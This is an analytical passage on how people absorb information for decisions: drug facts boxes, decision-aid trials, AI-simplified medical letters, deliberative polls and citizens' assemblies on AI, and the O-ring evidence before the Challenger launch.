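A later trial with 2,944 people tested the effect of adding background information to the box. Some drugs have been shown only to lower cholesterol, while others have been shown to prevent heart attacks, and a reader may not realise that these are different. With a short explanation of the difference, 71% chose the drug that prevented heart attacks, compared with 59% without it. A similar note about the uncertain safety of new drugs raised the share choosing an older, equally effective drug from 34%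 to 53%. Schwartz and Woloshin had a stake in these results because they co-founded and held shares in a company called Informulary, but other researchers have also tested the format.

The 2009 trials couldn't show whether the table's layout or its contents helped, because the comparison groups never saw the benefit data. Brick, McDowell and Freeman (2020), in *Risk communication in tables versus text*, gave 2,305 people in the UK the same facts about either antibiotics for ear infections or flu vaccination, as a table or as ordinary text. People could look at the information while they answered questions, and they got 79.6% right with the table and 69.7% with the text. The table helped at every level of education. So the layout helps, but most of the large gap in 2009 probably came from telling people something that the advertisements had left out.

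Better understanding didn't change what people chose. In the table group, 63% would have recommended the treatment to a relative, compared with 61% in the text group. Brick and colleagues suggest that both groups may have understood enough to decide, or that people already had firm views. Both treatments had benefits and harms, so the researchers couldn't tell whether anyone had chosen badly.

About six weeks later, 72% of the participants took the test again without the information in front of them. Scores fell to 30% for the table and 28% for the text. Guessing on the multiple-choice questions alone would give about 13%. Almost nobody could recall an exact number. When the researchers showed them the page again, scores returned to 78% and 65%. Patients are therefore better off keeping the page than relying on memory.

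The result also casts some doubt on the consent studies. All but one of the questionnaires that Pietrzykowski and Smilowska reviewed tested people from memory, sometimes long after they had signed. Some participants may have understood the trial when they agreed and forgotten it later. But forgetting can't fully explain the low scores, because several studies found poor understanding within hours or days of signing.

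Facts boxes remain mostly a private initiative. The FDA said in the early 2010s that it needed another three to five years to study the evidence, despite requests from Congress and its own advisers. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System*, a 2026 review that Woloshin co-wrote, still argues for putting data on benefits and harms side by side. It reproduces a box for the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab. Together, the two main trials showed no meaningful difference from placebo in memory, reasoning or daily functioning, while the drug could cause swelling or bleeding in the brain.

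### Two hundred trials of decision aids

The broadest evidence comes from Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical research. In *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), Stacey, Lewis and colleagues pooled 209 randomised trials with 107,698 participants. The aids covered 71 decisions, including heart treatments, cancer screening and joint replacement. The comparison groups got usual care, which could mean general information or nothing.

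People who used a decision aid scored 11.9 points higher out of 100 on knowledge tests than people who didn't. They were 1.94 times as likely to have an accurate idea of the risks, and 1.75 times as likely to make an informed choice that matched their values. Fewer of them left the decision to the clinician. The two groups did not differ in how much they regretted their choice.

The two ratios, like "nearly half", are hard to interpret without a baseline. If 20% of people judge the risks accurately without an aid, multiplying by 1.94 still leaves most people wrong, but if 45% do, it leaves about one in eight wrong. The result on values matters most to a principal but is the least certain of these. It comes from only 21 of the 209 trials, which is why Cochrane's *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions* reports only moderate confidence in it.

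Decision aids took up very little of the doctor's time. When patients used one during the consultation, it lasted a minute and a half longer on average. When they used one beforehand, the consultation was three minutes shorter, though that difference could be due to chance. A person can read about 360 words in ninety seconds, which isn't enough to close an expertise gap, so the gains must have come mostly from selecting and presenting information better.

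Decision aids don't always improve patients' knowledge. In *Effect of a patient decision aid on shared decision making*, a 2026 trial in people with thyroid cancer, 38 patients with an aid and 35 without one had the same average score on a knowledge test. Both groups reported feeling well informed, so the usual consultation may already have told them what they needed. The trial was also too small to detect a modest gain.

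### Explanations written by AI

Language models can now rewrite medical documents in plain language for each patient, which would take most doctors too long by hand. *Comprehension of an artificial intelligence-generated discharge letter versus a traditional discharge letter* describes two experiments with a letter GPT-4 wrote for a patient leaving hospital. Among 341 adults recruited online, the median comprehension score was 4 with the AI letter and 2 with the usual one. Even among 791 medical and nursing students, the median was higher with the AI letter, at 4 compared with 3. The researchers assigned letters by whether a person's age was odd or even, which is weaker than randomising, and the readers weren't the patients the letter was about.

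*Psychological Impact of AI-Simplified Brain MRI Reports*, a randomised trial, also found that people understood a brain scan report significantly better after an AI system had simplified it. The prompt was a request for the report in simple terms, such as a patient might type.

These experiments tested whether people could understand a document. The discharge letter questions covered the diagnosis, treatment, investigations and follow-up, which a patient needs to know to carry out a plan already made. To choose between plans, a patient also needs to know the alternatives and their risks, and a model that faithfully simplifies a letter won't add them if the doctor left them out. *Layperson-Friendly AI Translation of Medical Documents to Improve Doctor–Patient Communication* (Hasani, Richter and colleagues, 2025) describes plans for two randomised trials closer to the decision. In one, neurosurgery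 patients would receive a plain-language version of their documents, checked by a medical professional, before discussing treatment.

### The case against mandated disclosure

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider are much more pessimistic about informing people. They study *mandated disclosure*, in which the law requires one party to give another information before a choice, as with consent forms, loan terms and privacy policies. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010), they blame the failure partly on the politicians who pass the mandates and the companies that comply with them. But the main reason they give is that the people who receive disclosures can't make good use of them.

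One difficulty is that nobody has time to read every disclosure. In their later book, Ben-Shahar and Schneider imagine a day in the life of someone who reads them all. In Bubb's retelling in *TMI?*, the person pauses the morning news to read the small print in a commercial, then faces a breakfast full of labels. Each disclosure may be reasonable on its own, but they all draw on the same limited attention, so each new one leaves less for the rest.

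The other difficulty is that clear wording helps little when the reader lacks the concepts behind it, as with the trial participants who didn't grasp randomisation. Tam and colleagues found that people with less education were less likely to understand randomisation. Explaining each concept makes the document longer, which worsens the problem of attention. Ben-Shahar and Schneider therefore doubt that better drafting can make disclosure work. Ben-Shahar (2014) writes in *More Than You Wanted to Know* that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good". In *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2015) want policymakers to work out which problems need a serious response and what would help, rather than add another form.

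Critics reply that this condemns all disclosure for the faults of bad disclosure. The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* argues that the two professors overreach and ignore many situations in which disclosure seems to work. Drug advertising is a good example for the critics. American rules require advertisements to include a true statement about a drug's effectiveness, but the FDA interprets this as a statement of what the drug is for, so a company can comply without revealing how well its drug works. When Woloshin, Schwartz and colleagues examined magazine advertisements, only 13% gave any data on benefits. The facts box trials suggest that many readers would use such data if advertisements included it.

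For a single serious medical choice, the critics have the stronger argument, because Ben-Shahar's claim that disclosure cannot be fixed is hard to reconcile with the Cochrane results. But people in those trials usually had one aid for one decision, so the trials provide little evidence about how people cope with many disclosures. If a good one-page summary has 400 words and a person receives 20 a day, reading them would take 34 minutes a day, not counting time to think about what they mean. Decision aids work partly because they are rare, and somebody has to decide which choices deserve one.

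### What the patient still takes on trust

A facts box saves the patient from reading hundreds of pages, but someone else has decided what to include. Schwartz and Woloshin acknowledge that each box requires many decisions, including which trials and outcomes to use. They wrote a handbook to make these decisions consistent, and seven FDA reviewers tried it in 2007. For the consumer version, Schwartz and Woloshin propose using the longest and largest late-stage trial that measured outcomes patients would notice. Another expert can follow the same rules and check the result, but a patient who needs the box can't.

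Readers can't easily notice what a document leaves out. Zometa is a drug for dangerously high calcium levels in people with cancer. Its official label warned that a dose of 8 milligrams, twice the approved amount, could damage the kidneys. It didn't mention that mortality in the trials had risen from 19% to 33% at that dose. A doctor who read the warning would naturally assume that it covered the worst known harms.

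Decision aids can have similar gaps. *Decision Aids for Prostate Cancer Screening Choice* pooled 19 trials and found that the aids gave most of the crucial information on benefits and harms but typically left out how accurate the tests were. Without the error rates, a man can't work out what a positive result would mean, as in the mammogram example. He may not know that this can be calculated, so he has no reason to ask for the missing numbers.

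Patients therefore still defer to others, but at an earlier stage. They no longer have to let the doctor choose the treatment, but they have to let the aid's developers choose which outcomes to include. This is a smaller concession because the developers can publish their rules for other experts to inspect, and one inspection serves every patient who uses the aid. Developers can also test drafts on patients, as the decision box project planned to do, and add whatever people ask about. This works for concerns such as weight gain or time off work, but less well for harms that patients have never heard of. Also, the Abilify trials lasted only six weeks, so no choice of outcomes from them could tell patients what happens after a year.

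## Citizens given a few days to learn a policy question

Patients have a strong reason to read a decision aid, because they will live with the result. Citizens have much less reason to study immigration law or carbon prices, since one vote among millions is unlikely to change the policy. The economist Anthony Downs called this "rational ignorance" in 1957. Some political scientists try to overcome this by choosing people at random, giving them a few days with good materials and experts, and then asking what they think.

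If the group resembles the public, its conclusions suggest what everyone might think after the same preparation. For a government to act on them would be a form of idealisation, because most of the public would know no more than before. But the government would be relying on what real people concluded after learning about the question, rather than guessing what informed people would conclude.

### Polls and assemblies

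James Fishkin of Stanford University pioneered the *deliberative poll*, which Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) describe in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* The organisers draw a random sample and survey its members before they have seen any materials. Participants then get a briefing book with the best arguments for and against each proposal. An advisory committee whose members hold differing views checks the book for balance. Over a long weekend, participants discuss the proposals in small moderated groups, and each group agrees on questions to put to a panel of experts who disagree with one another. At the end, participants privately answer the same questionnaire. Where possible, a control group answers both surveys without taking part, which helps to separate the effect of the weekend from the effect of the news.

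A *citizens' assembly* usually has fewer people and more time than a deliberative poll, and its members have to agree on recommendations. They meet over several weekends, in three stages that Climate Assembly UK lists as learning, discussion and decision-making. A deliberative poll measures how participants' individual answers change, without asking them to agree, and it needs a large group to measure that reliably.

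### America in One Room

The best-known deliberative poll brought 526 registered voters to Dallas from Thursday afternoon to Sunday lunchtime in September 2019, with another 844 people as a control group. Participants had a 90-minute small-group discussion and a 90-minute session with experts on each of five issues: immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. That comes to 15 hours for 47 proposals, or about 19 minutes per proposal. In a group of about 13, an equal share of the discussion gave each person roughly seven minutes to speak on an issue.

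Many opinions changed a lot. Among Republicans, support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%. The Stanford Center for Deliberative Democracy's *America in One Room* reports that overall support for a $15 minimum wage fell from 54% to 39%. Support for "baby bonds", a bond for each child born, fell from 43% to 13%, while support for rejoining the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement, rose from 47% to 74%. The control group's opinions hardly changed.

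Participants' average score on seven knowledge questions rose from 46% to 60%, while the control group's rose by one percentage point. The 14-point gain equals about one more correct answer out of seven. The questions covered facts such as the number of undocumented immigrants and the tax rate on capital gains.

Some effects lasted. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, by Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, found significant differences in how the two groups intended to vote when they were surveyed again about a year later. But the organisers of a later poll on climate, when asked whether people go back to their old opinions, conceded that this happens "to some degree" (Stanford Center for Deliberative Democracy, *America in One Room Climate and Energy*).

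### A climate assembly

Climate Assembly UK spent longer on a narrower and more technical subject. Newcastle University's *Evaluation of CAUK* explains that six parliamentary committees asked 108 randomly selected people how the country could meet its legal target of net zero by 2050. A country reaches net zero when it removes as much greenhouse gas from the air as it emits. Members met in person over three weekends. The subject was still too large for everyone to study in full, so they split into groups on travel, the home, and what people buy.

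The evaluators found that members learned more about climate change and the challenge of reaching net zero. Members also changed their minds about how achievable the target was, which Newcastle University (2021) attributes partly to the expert panels and partly to what members heard from one another. Surveys published by Involve, a public participation charity, show that the share who were "very concerned" about climate change rose from 46% to 57% during the assembly and had reached 72% a year after it ended. The later rise is harder to attribute to the assembly, because members kept hearing about climate change after they went home.

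The assembly's report also listed principles to guide the government, including fairness, freedom and choice, and protecting nature. UKERC's *Climate change, net zero and the many assemblies of citizens* warns that the full report runs to over 500 pages. At 400 words a page, a minister reading at Brysbaert's average speed would need about 14 hours to read it.

### Assemblies and polls on AI

In spring 2026, Snohomish County in Washington state asked 29 randomly selected residents how its administration should use AI. Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government* reports that they worked for about 40 hours over three weekends and heard from university researchers, a law professor and people from technology companies. Al Hleileh, one of the experts, said that officials usually ask about procurement and technical standards. The residents wanted to know who is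 accountable when an algorithm influences a decision about a permit or a benefit, and whether the person affected would ever find out.

They recommended that AI systems should never be solely responsible for decisions affecting people's rights or benefits. They also wanted the county to disclose its use of AI, test new systems in pilot projects, and have them regularly reviewed for errors and bias. These recommendations cover what the county should care about and who should be accountable, but specialists would still have to work out how to test a system for bias.

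Other groups reached similar conclusions. In French-speaking Switzerland, 40 citizens made 20 proposals centred on privacy, transparency and human control, according to EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI*. In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India took part in a deliberative poll on AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that they favoured using agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of medical and financial ones, but became more open to these if users had safeguards such as approving an action before it was final. Groups on three continents may agree this closely because they are drawing mostly on values they already held.

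### What a weekend teaches

An earlier poll on chatbots measured technical learning more directly. In October 2023, Meta and Stanford brought together 1,545 people in four countries for a weekend of online discussion, with 1,108 people as controls. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) gives the share of participants who answered each of five questions correctly before and after the discussion. The briefing materials contained all the answers.

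| Question | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A way of using chatbots | 39.8% → 45.2% | 40.2% → 45.1% | 59.8% → 63.0% | 69.1% → 76.0% |
| Challenges of using them | 23.1% → 26.3% | 30.8% → 43.4% | 33.4% → 46.6% | 51.2% → 63.4% |
| How they work | 38.2% → 36.5% | 43.9% → 49.4% | 40.5% → 46.8% | 29.5% → 37.3% |
| What "hallucination" means | 25.3% → 32.7% | 39.5% → 60.0% | 29.1% → 45.5% | 34.0% → 49.6% |
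| What data they learn from | 22.9% → 27.3% | 27.7% → 41.3% | 12.9% → 21.2% | 19.5% → 24.4% |

Participants learned most about hallucination (when a chatbot makes something up), which is probably also the most useful of the five facts for an ordinary user. But after a weekend devoted to chatbots, fewer than half the participants in every country except Germany could say what hallucination means. In each of the four countries, fewer than half could pick out an accurate description of how chatbots work. Some questions had several partly correct answers, so the scores may understate what people knew.

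It is less clear that this ignorance mattered. Many of the 38 proposals were about questions like whether a chatbot should tell users that it isn't human, or whether people should be free to have romantic relationships with one. A person can have a well-considered view on these without knowing what data the chatbot learned from. Similarly, someone may need only a rough idea of the cost of baby bonds to turn against them. The tests also measured memory, and the facts box trials showed that people who forget almost every number can still use the numbers when they have the page in front of them.

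Even so, little evidence suggests that new facts caused most of the changes in opinion. Fishkin and colleagues note that in deliberative polls that tested the parts of the process separately, people who only received information changed their opinions little or not at all. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) found that the support people expressed during discussion strongly predicted how their group's opinions would shift. The link was stronger when speakers justified their views well, but it made no difference whether their arguments were new. If participants had mainly been learning new facts, new arguments should have had more effect than familiar ones.

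The participants do seem to have learned about one another. After the weekend in Dallas, 95% agreed that they had learned a lot about people very different from themselves. A Republican who hears how a refugee policy affects someone in the room has learned something that may well be relevant to the decision, even though no knowledge test would measure it.

None of these studies can show that the participants' final opinions were better, because a policy question like the minimum wage has no known correct answer, as the GPQA questions did. A much harder test than the seven questions in Dallas would be to have participants predict what each proposal would do, such as how many jobs a $15 minimum wage would cost, and compare their predictions with those of economists who disagree on the policy. A participant who could make such predictions would have learned enough to judge the technical part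 of the question.

### Objections and replies

Whoever writes the briefing strongly influences what participants learn. The organisers reply that people with opposing views check it. Experts from both parties prepared and vetted the Dallas booklet, and the results didn't all favour one side, since Republicans moved most on immigration and Democrats on expensive economic programmes. This is good evidence against partisan bias, but both parties could still have overlooked the same consideration.

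The results of the 2021 climate poll are more open to dispute. Its 962 participants shifted towards doing more about climate change on 66 of 72 propositions, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Together For Our Planet*. Bürgerrat's *America in One Room* (2021) reports that the share of Republicans who accepted that humans are changing the climate rose from 35% to 54%. Scientists would say that these people had learned something true, while someone who distrusted the briefing would say that it had persuaded them. The survey results are consistent with both accounts. A sponsor's interest in the result raises a similar worry. Meta makes chatbots, and after the forum it ran with Stanford, more participants in all four countries thought that AI had a positive impact.

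Groups can also push their members towards a shared view. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that discussion tends to make like-minded groups more extreme, because members hear mostly arguments for their own side and want to fit in. Fishkin and colleagues reply that their design counters both pressures. They assign people to groups at random, moderators bring up the arguments on each side, and nobody votes by a show of hands. Climate Assembly UK did hold votes, but they were secret, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A*. In Dallas, Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on all five of the most divisive immigration proposals, the opposite of what one would expect from Sunstein's argument for a divided public. People may still have softened their views out of politeness after three days together, and a private questionnaire only partly guards against that.

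The sample may be less random than it sounds. In the chatbot poll, about a third of the people first surveyed said they were interested in taking part, and 39% of those invited took part. The organisers weighted the results by age, gender and education, and found that participants had started with similar opinions to the control group. But they had also drawn the control group from interested people, so this comparison can't show whether either group resembled everyone else.

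The cost per participant is high because organisers pay for recruitment, experts and moderators, and often for travel and hotels. When asked whether they could hold a poll on meeting a 2030 emissions target, Stanford's organisers answered that it was "a question of funding and timing". Moving polls online helps. For the chatbot poll, Stanford's software ran the speaking queue, prompted quiet participants and moved groups through the agenda, and the event attracted almost twice as many people as planned.

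Software doesn't reduce the time each person has to spend. The Snohomish assembly took about 1,160 hours of residents' time to advise one county on one subject. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *Habermolt*, regard human attention as the basic constraint and propose that AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, which would save that time, but people wouldn't learn about the question. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* reports on a proposal for a permanent assembly on AI. If some of its members stayed on, they wouldn't have to relearn the background for each new question.

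### Citizens for aims, experts for means

If people learn more about values than about technical matters in a weekend, it seems natural to divide the work accordingly. The philosopher Thomas Christiano defends an arrangement in which citizens choose society's aims, while legislators and experts work out how to achieve them. Citizens then need to know what they want and what they would have to give up for it, but not how the policy works. Xiyue (2026) similarly holds in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* that supporting public deliberation doesn't settle which questions about AI an assembly should answer.

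Parliament had already fixed the aim in law when it asked the members of Climate Assembly UK about the means. Members had plenty to say because the means affect people differently. A tax on petrol and a ban on petrol cars might cut emissions by the same amount, but the tax would be hardest on poorer drivers, while the ban would take the choice away from everyone. An engineer can estimate the emissions from each, but choosing between them also requires a view on fairness and freedom, which were among the principles the members had listed.

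The same difficulty arises with the minimum wage. In Dallas, support for raising it fell, but support for extending a tax credit for low earners to more middle-class workers rose from 73% to 81%. Both policies would increase some workers' incomes, but employers and their customers would pay for a higher minimum wage, while taxpayers would pay for the credit. Economists can estimate how many jobs would be lost, but it is up to citizens to decide who ought to pay.

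Technical settings can also hide value judgements. Suppose a county uses AI to look for fraud in 10,000 benefit claims, of which 500 are fraudulent. At one setting, the system flags 400 of the fraudulent claims and 950 honest ones. At a stricter setting, it flags 300 fraudulent claims and 190 honest ones. The stricter setting spares 760 honest people an investigation but lets another 100 fraudulent claims through. Telling the engineers to "reduce fraud without harming honest claimants" doesn't settle which to use. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued more generally in 1953 that scientists have to decide how much evidence is enough, and that this depends on how bad it would be to be wrong.

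Citizens' aims also depend on the means of achieving them. A citizen who supports net zero because they assume it will be cheap may reconsider after learning the cost, and the British members' views of what was achievable changed as they heard from the experts. So citizens can't settle their aims before the experts start work.

A better arrangement would have experts bring the important choices back to citizens in a form they can use. The fraud example can be reduced to four numbers, which a resident of Snohomish County could weigh without knowing how the software works. This is feasible for a handful of choices, but a large system involves thousands, and noticing which of them contain a value judgement takes technical knowledge. The experts who pick out those choices have much the same power as the people who write the briefing book, and usually nobody from the other side checks their selection.

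## The night before the Challenger launch

On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets for NASA's space shuttles, had about six hours to prepare briefing materials, far less time than the organisers of a citizens' assembly can take. NASA planned to launch the shuttle *Challenger* the next morning in freezing weather, and the engineers feared that the cold would stop the seals in the boosters from working. They failed to prevent the launch. Hot gas leaked through a joint in the right-hand booster, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, killing all seven people on board.

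Nobody graphed the most important evidence before the launch, although the graph needs just 23 points and takes less than a minute to read.

### Who had to decide

According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986), two levels of senior NASA management, headed by Jesse Moore and Arnold Aldrich, were responsible for the launch. Thiokol dealt with Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. Mulloy reported to Stanley Reinartz, who reported to Aldrich.

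Moore and Aldrich were therefore the principals, but neither learned of the engineers' objection before the launch. A deputy manager at Marshall suggested alerting Aldrich, and Reinartz chose not to. Mulloy did speak to Aldrich late that night, but about the ships that would collect the boosters from the sea. Mulloy later testified that his own level of management was responsible for the seal issue and had resolved it.

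In practice, managers at Marshall and Thiokol settled the question by telephone.

| Florida time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:30 pm | Thiokol's engineers in Utah meet to discuss the forecast |
| 5:45 pm | On a first call, Thiokol suggests waiting until noon or the afternoon |
| 8:45 pm | A second call begins, using charts that Thiokol has faxed |
| 10:30 pm | Thiokol leaves the call to confer in private |
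| 11:00 pm | Thiokol returns and recommends launching |
| 9:38 am | Planned launch (the actual launch was two hours later) |

### What the engineers knew about the cold

Each booster was a stack of steel segments, with two rubber O-rings sealing each joint, the second as a backup for the first. At ignition, the pressure bent the joint and widened the gap, so the rings had to spring outwards quickly to keep the joint sealed. Thiokol had told Marshall in August 1985 that the backup ring would seal during the first 0.17 seconds but had only a slight chance of sealing after 0.33 seconds.

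Cold rubber is stiff and springs back slowly. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, compared sealing a joint with it to pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. His colleague Arnold Thompson had tested this in early 1985 by squeezing a ring between two metal plates and then moving the plates slightly apart. *Representation and Misrepresentation* (Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues, 2002) reports that the ring never lost contact at 100°F (38°C), but lost it for 2.4 seconds at 75°F and for more than ten minutes at 50°F. The test left out the gas pressure that helps push the ring into place in a real booster, so these times don't show how long a joint would leak in flight.

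Two earlier flights gave more direct evidence. In January 1985, after unusually cold weather in Florida, a shuttle took off with its rings at a calculated 53°F (12°C). Hot gas got past the first ring in two joints and left jet-black grease around arcs of 80 and 110 degrees. In October 1985, gas also got past a ring at 75°F, but left light grey traces over a much smaller arc. Boisjoly had inspected the parts himself and thought the difference in colour and extent showed the effect of cold.

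Other evidence suggested that the rings could still seal in the cold. Thiokol had fired four boosters on the ground with their rings at 47 to 50°F, and the seals had held. Mulloy also cited two tests at 30°F in which a ring held back cold gas, though not in a real joint.

### How Thiokol changed its recommendation

The engineers made some of the charts by hand that evening while others were already going through the fax machine. Boisjoly took one unchanged from an earlier presentation in Washington. Six of the 13 charts had no data on temperature or damage, and together they gave O-ring temperatures for only two of the 24 earlier flights.

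Robert Lund, Thiokol's head of engineering, recommended against launching if the rings were colder than 53°F, the lowest ring temperature on any previous flight. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F. Someone on the call objected that gas had also got past a ring at 75°F. When NASA's participants asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice.

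Thiokol then asked for five minutes to confer in private, but the discussion lasted thirty. Thompson sketched the joint for the managers and Boisjoly showed them his photographs, but neither changed their minds. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager present, told Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat", and Lund gave way. He later testified that Thiokol usually had to prove to Marshall that a rocket was ready, but that evening had found itself trying to prove that the rocket would fail. When the call resumed, Thiokol reported that the data were inconclusive and recommended launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

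Mulloy denied telling Thiokol to reconsider. The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer.

### Twenty-three flights on one graph

NASA had recovered the boosters from 23 of the 24 earlier flights, and each pair had six primary O-rings in the joints that worried the engineers. Simonoff (1999), in *The Flight of the Space Shuttle Challenger*, lists the temperature and number of damaged rings for each flight. Here "damage" includes both rings that hot gas had partly burned away and rings that it had leaked past. Grouped by temperature, the record looks like this:

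| Temperature | Flights | Flights with damage | Damaged rings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53–63°F | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 66–69°F | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 70–75°F | 8 | 3 | 4 |
| 76–81°F | 5 | 0 | 0 |

All four flights at 63°F or below had damage, compared with three of the 19 warmer ones, or 16%. If temperature made no difference, the seven damaged flights would be a random selection from the 23. The chance that they would include the four coldest is (7/23) × (6/22) × (5/21) × (4/20), or about 1 in 250. This somewhat overstates the evidence, because the 63°F cutoff was chosen after looking at the data.

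Leaving out the undamaged flights hides this pattern. The seven flights with damage launched at 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F. The coldest and the warmest each had two damaged rings and the others had one, so a graph of them is roughly U-shaped. It shows damage in both cold and warm weather, and someone looking at it might reasonably decide that temperature wasn't the cause. But the graph would look the same whether the three damaged flights in warm weather were three out of three or three out of 300. As with the mammogram results, interpreting the number of bad cases requires knowing the total.

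Sources disagree about whether anyone saw the misleading graph that night. In a statistical paper whose introduction Cherry reprints in *Challenger*, Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989) report that a graph of the damaged flights played an important role in the discussion. Simonoff writes that two Thiokol employees produced the graph afterwards to illustrate the reasoning. His account fits the faxed charts better, since they didn't contain enough temperatures to draw the graph. The Rogers Commission found that managers had compared only flights with damage, which they could have done without a graph by comparing the flight at 75°F with the one at 53°F.

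### The risk at 31°F and at 60°F

Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley used the full record to estimate the risk. Their method, logistic regression, finds the curve that best relates the chance of an event to some other quantity, in this case temperature. Simonoff's version of the calculation gives:

log-odds that a ring suffers damage = 5.085 − 0.1156 × temperature in °F

The odds are the chance of damage divided by the chance of no damage, and the log-odds are their natural logarithm. Each extra degree Fahrenheit lowers the odds by about 11%. At 60°F (16°C), the formula gives each ring a 14% chance of damage, so on average about one of the six would be damaged. At 31°F (−1°C), the chance is 82%, so on average about five would be damaged.

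A damaged ring doesn't necessarily destroy a shuttle, since all the earlier flights with damage had landed safely. Dalal and his co-authors therefore also estimated the chance that a joint would fail catastrophically, which they put at 13% or more at 31°F and 2% or more at 60°F. If those minimums were the true probabilities, waiting for 60°F would have saved, on average, about 0.8 of the seven lives on board.

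These estimates extend the curve 22 degrees below the coldest earlier flight. In a similar analysis, datavis.ca, a website on data graphics, describes the range of uncertainty at 31°F as quite wide. The estimates also depend heavily on single flights. When Simonoff leaves out the October 1985 flight, the estimated chance of damage to each ring at 31°F rises from 82% to 96%. But NASA didn't need a precise figure to decide. Losing a shuttle and its crew is so much worse than a delay of a few hours or days that even a much smaller difference in risk would have justified waiting.

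### Whether a better graph would have stopped the launch

Edward Tufte, who writes about the display of data, blames the charts. In his 1997 chapter *Visual and Statistical Thinking*, he plots a damage score against temperature for every flight. He extends the axis left to include the forecast of 26 to 29°F, so the reader can see how much colder the planned launch would be than any earlier one. With the right graph or table, he argues, "no one would have dared to risk the Challenger in such cold weather". He accepts that the engineers had the right theory. He thinks they failed to show the cause and the effect together, and that they invited the objection about the flight at 75°F by concentrating on leaks. That flight's rings had leaked but not burned, so it would have looked much less serious on a scale that included burning.

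Robison, Boisjoly and two of Robison's students reply that the engineers couldn't have drawn Tufte's graph. They had ring temperatures for only two flights. In September 1985, Boisjoly had asked for the air temperature at each launch but never received it. Air temperatures alone wouldn't have been enough, because the rings warm up slowly. On the January 1985 flight, the air was at 64°F when the rings were at 53°F. To calculate the ring temperatures for the other flights, the engineers would also have needed to know how long each shuttle had stood on the launch pad and in what weather.

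They also argue that Tufte's graph measures the wrong thing. The engineers were less worried about a ring slowly burning than about one too stiff to seal at all, so the leaks mattered to them, and they took the flight at 75°F as a sign that the design was unsafe even in warm weather. NASA had decided in August 1985 to keep flying while Thiokol worked on a new design. The engineers had lost the argument for stopping altogether, so they asked NASA not to go beyond the conditions it had already tried.

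Boisjoly had a personal interest in this reply, but its point about missing data is convincing. He testified in 1986 that he had told the people on the call about his failed attempts to get test data, and the charts contain only two flight temperatures. Robison and colleagues' accusation that Tufte mixed air and ring temperatures is weaker, because the Rogers Commission and Dalal's paper both describe the temperatures in their own graphs as those of the joints or rings. Tufte is right that a full graph would have answered the objection about the flight at 75°F, but wrong to blame the engineers for not drawing one, because they didn't have the data.

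### Years of acceptable damage

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), discussed in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan traces the decision back to earlier flights. She argues that engineers and managers had gradually got used to damaged seals, which she calls the "normalization of deviance". When a flight came back with damage, they investigated it, judged it tolerable, and from then on treated that amount as normal.

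The Commission's evidence fits this account. The designers had expected that hot gas would never touch the rings, but hot gas burned one on the second shuttle flight, in 1981. NASA and Thiokol responded to later damage by raising the amount they considered acceptable. In July 1985, Marshall imposed a formal constraint on further launches because of the seals, but Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row. Aldrich testified that the booster project didn't class the burning as an anomaly, so it never entered the system that would have alerted him.

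*Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the Marshall center, summarises the Commission's view that managers knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. Vaughan thinks they mostly followed their usual rules, which required hard engineering data before anyone changed the conditions for a launch. Boisjoly's photographs and sense of danger didn't meet that standard. A graph of all the flights might have met it, which makes Tufte's claim more plausible. But IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) describes NASA's resistance to estimating risks as probabilities, and quotes the agency's former head of reliability as saying "Statistics don't count for anything". Managers who shared that attitude might have dismissed the graph too.

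### Time to read and time to find what to read

The people on the call had plenty of time to absorb a summary, and another hour with the same charts would have added little. Hardy recalled that they spent two to two and a half hours on about 14 charts, or roughly ten minutes on each. A summary such as "All four flights below 65°F had damaged seals, compared with three of the 19 warmer ones" takes about four seconds to read at the average reading speed Brysbaert found.

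The deadline took away the time the engineers needed to find that sentence. They would first have had to pick temperature out of several possible causes. They also suspected the putty that protected the rings, whose formula had changed, and a leak test that NASA had made more forceful, which could push a ring out of position. Dirt as small as a hair could also spoil a seal. Then they would have had to realise that the undamaged flights mattered, and work out 22 missing temperatures. If each took 15 minutes, one person would have needed five and a half hours, but five people could have finished in little more than an hour. If they had the weather records and the right idea, they might have managed it before the 8:45 call, but they had no time to do the same for every other possible cause.

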